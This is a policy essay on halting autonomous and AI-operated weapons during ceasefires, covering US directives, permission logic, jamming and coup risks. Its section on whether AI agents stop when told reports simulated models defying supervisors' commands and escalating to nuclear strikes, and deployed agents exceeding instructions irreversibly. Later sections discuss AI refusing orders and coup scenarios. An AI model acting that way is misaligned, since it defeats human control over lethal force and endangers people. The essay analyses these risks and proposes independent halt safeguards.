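The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include a commander's decision to send out a weapon that then picks its own targets. In June 2026 a defense official misleadingly told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that American policy had never required this or even used the phrase.

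Under the 2023 text, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour.

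The Department of Defense's 2012 rule was looser and limited only the time. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the limit on area is new, and that the 2012 text required tests to "ensure" all this, while the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence". The 2023 text is stricter about operator input, however. In 2012 a weapon that ran into its limits had to "seek" an operator's input before continuing, but in 2023 it had to "obtain" it, which a drone with a dead radio can't do.

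This rule covers a weapon that can't finish its attack within its limits, but a ceasefire can begin while a weapon is still within them. Suppose a commander permits a loitering munition to attack tanks inside a ten-kilometre square until 18:00. At 15:50 its communications link fails, and at 16:00 a ceasefire begins. At 16:30 it finds a tank inside the square. The commander no longer wants the attack, but the munition is still within its permitted time and area and can't detect that anything has changed. If the commander had known about the ceasefire when he launched the munition, he could have prevented this by setting the time limit at 16:00.

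The directive doesn't cover mines, which go on killing after a ceasefire without any AI. Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered another update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could weaken existing safeguards, including procedures that ensure operators can terminate an attack. He also feared that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons so that they hit the wrong people, according to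 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### How a weapon should regain permission to fire

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, took up a narrower problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone that loses its link or its view of the target should lose permission to attack. But if the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the drone regains full permission as soon as it gets one good reading, even if the link has returned only for a moment.

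Oktenli proposes taking permissions away at once and restoring them slowly. The idea comes from hysteresis in engineering. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth. Under his proposal, a weapon would regain a permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, a separate source has confirmed it, or an operator has approved it again. The permission would also lapse if the target or the software version changed before the weapon fired.

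Suppose an enemy jams a drone for eight seconds out of every ten. If the drone regains permission to fire after one good reading, it can fire a fifth of the time, and the enemy chooses when. If it needs 30 seconds of good readings in a row, it can't fire while the jamming lasts.

One objection is that the enemy would then jam constantly to create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that firing on bad evidence doesn't defeat jamming either. He would withdraw only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence, so the drone could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return home. It might also keep permission to attack certain targets if several of its own sensors agreed.

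He is writing about sensors and radio links. His last concession would be a problem in a ceasefire, because a drone with good sensors and a dead radio could keep attacking tanks. But his main rule suits orders to stop very well. A drone could halt on any plausible order and resume only on a fully verified one, the reverse of what Captain Warrington did in 1815.

### How much damage a delay can do

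The damage a force does after its government decides to stop is roughly its rate of attack multiplied by the time it takes to stop. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. At that rate, a force that took six hours to stop, the gap the Allies allowed in 1918, would strike about 250 more targets, compared with about four if it took six minutes.

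Faster communication can therefore make up for faster targeting only if the lag shrinks by the same factor as the strike rate grows. At ten times the pace, a six-minute lag would mean about 42 more strikes, and a six-hour lag about 2,500.

The average lag can hide a few units that keep striking long after the order. Suppose 98 per cent of the force stops within six minutes, while the other 2 per cent has lost its links and carries on at its usual rate for six hours. The connected drones and aircraft make about four more strikes, and the disconnected ones make about five. An army would reduce the total more by giving every drone a permission that expires after, say, 20 minutes unless headquarters renews it than by getting the order to the connected ones in three minutes. The 2 per cent would then make about 0.3 strikes on average. But an enemy could disarm the drones by jamming their links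 for 20 minutes.

These figures are rough. Striking 1,000 targets a day is probably a peak, and an air force can reach it only with a long target list prepared in advance. People approved the strikes in Iran, so they could have stopped approving them as soon as they heard of an order to halt. The rate of strikes could also rise just before a deadline, as gunners' rate of fire did in 1918.

### Which human obstacles would shrink, remain or grow

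Slow communication is the obstacle most likely to shrink. A headquarters could send every connected drone a coded halt order in seconds, without the runners General Haan needed in 1918, and no staff officer would rewrite the order along the way.

Ambition and fear should matter less too. *Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that military robots are not afraid and "don't forget their orders" (*Warfare* (2026)). Unlike Private Gunther, a drone has no reputation to restore in the last minute of a war. But generals would still have careers, and a general whose superiors judge him by targets destroyed could set his drones' limits as widely as the order allows. The drones would then carry out his interpretation of the order exactly.

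Some ceasefire terms would still be unclear. No software could have worked out where the line of 22 October 1973 ran, or whether the ceasefire of April 2026 covered Lebanon. But programmers need exact coordinates and times, so a government that uses drones might come under pressure to settle such questions earlier, though the enemy's programmers could still enter a different line.

The effect on self-defence is harder to predict. A drone can shoot back faster than a person, and two automated forces could start exchanging fire before anyone had asked who shot first. Small Wars Journal compares this danger to a "flash crash", a sudden collapse in a market where computers do the trading. But a drone has no life to protect. At Rumaila, McCaffrey could argue that he might have lost men by waiting, while a commander of drones would lose only equipment. A government could therefore order drones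 not to return fire during a ceasefire, which it could hardly ask of soldiers. However, American policy currently leans towards defending drones. Directive 3000.09 waives its usual senior review for operator-supervised weapons that protect them from enemy equipment.

AI could make reports from the front better or worse. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that military systems log which model produced a recommendation, which rules applied and what people did about it. In October 1973 the Israeli cabinet depended on reports from the officers whose obedience was in question, but a minister with direct access to such logs would not have to. However, Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator log or video. If one fires after a ceasefire, its own government may not be able to establish what happened.

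Jamming is likely to become a greater obstacle to orders to stop fighting. A lieutenant who has lost his radio can still see that the enemy has stopped shooting, or recognise a messenger sent on foot. Soldiers also talk to each other across the front line. A drone has only the channels its designers gave it, and the enemy has good reason to attack those channels throughout the war. The jammers may still be running when both governments want the order to get through.

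The other obstacle that could grow is many weapons making the same mistake at once, because armies can copy one program to thousands of them. Suppose a force has 1,000 drones and each has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring an order to halt. If the faults are independent, about ten drones carry on, and there is practically no chance that all of them do. If the fault lies in software they share, there is a 99 per cent chance that every drone stops and a 1 per cent chance that none does. An average of ten drones carry on in both cases, but an enemy might treat ten stray drones as an accident and would be unlikely to see a thousand that way.

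Shared software also makes faults easier to correct. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to check, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to fix unintended behaviour. Reprogramming would help more in later ceasefires than in the first hour of the one where the fault appeared.

### Whether AI agents stop when told

The software that guides a drone into a tank usually can't understand an order. Halting it depends on whether the signal arrives and the switch works. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can interpret an instruction and weigh it against a goal. Armies are more likely to use these systems in headquarters than inside a missile.

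There is some evidence that AI systems do not always obey orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who found that models in simulations sometimes acted against a supervisor's commands, even launching nuclear strikes. They also describe an earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national leaders and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

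Those models are now several generations old, and a simulated crisis may not predict behaviour in a real one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) refers to more recent published incidents in which deployed AI agents exceeded their instructions and did things that nobody could undo. In November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, California sued the company, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

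None of this measures how often an agent stops when ordered to halt mid-task, which is what a government would need to know. An agent might exceed its instructions yet still obey a plain order to stop. It might also obey in tests but disobey when the order conflicts with a goal it has pursued for hours. Fujimoto and Benz add that nobody can yet check this by inspection. Arms inspectors could tell two Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows how an AI model will behave.

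A sensible precaution is to make the halt mechanism independent of the software it is meant to stop. Blycha and colleagues mention a commercial safety platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that uses separate hardware to isolate an AI agent if it tries to leave its enclosure. A weapon could similarly have a simple circuit that cuts power to its firing mechanism on command. The circuit would still have to receive the signal, but nobody would have to trust the AI to interpret the order correctly.

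### Forces that always obey and forces that can refuse

In 1918, German sailors stopped a battle that their admirals had planned without the government's knowledge. Uncrewed ships that always obeyed the admirals would have sailed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raised a similar worry about AI-enabled coups in April 2025. Someone who wants to seize power by force now needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but would not need it if AI did their work.

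Forces could instead be built to refuse some orders, such as an order to attack parliament. But such a system might also refuse to stop a war because it has wrongly classed the ceasefire as a trick or as unlawful. Like the sailors, software could misjudge what an order was for, and an enemy could feed it false evidence.

Some who want obedient machines reply that people can remain the check. Wei and Shu would bar any AI output from leading directly to lethal action without approval from an authorised person, who could refuse. Plenty of people can refuse now. CSIS estimates that a strike with a single drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. But armies are buying autonomy largely to reduce that number. If a dozen officers ran a whole fleet, an admiral would have far fewer people to persuade or replace than Hipper had in 1918.

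Governments and suppliers also disagree over who should write the rules for when a military AI model refuses orders. In early 2026 the Pentagon treated the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu argue that the state should control when a military model refuses, because otherwise a supplier with no command authority could narrow a government's choices. The White House takes a similar position in NSPM-11, which requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

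Their argument is strong against a company that could switch off an army in the middle of a war. It is less helpful against a coup, because both sides can belong to the state, as the cabinet and the admirals did in October 1918. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective", so an order to overthrow the government would presumably fall outside it. But somebody would still have to turn that phrase into instructions a machine could apply, and officials of the government in power would be best placed to do that.

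A more promising answer is to let a system refuse a narrow set of orders to use force, such as orders to attack its own country's parliament or courts, but never an order to stop. Such a rule would have allowed the sailors' refusal but not a refusal to halt. A mistaken halt is also usually easier to reverse than a mistaken attack.

An order to halt AI-operated forces can be part of a coup. Plotters who controlled the right codes could order the drones guarding a parliament to stand down and then walk in. An enemy with stolen codes could also halt an army under attack and destroy it. One safeguard would be to let any authorised commander halt his own units, but to require two or three separate officials to halt the whole force. That would delay a full halt by however long it took to find them.
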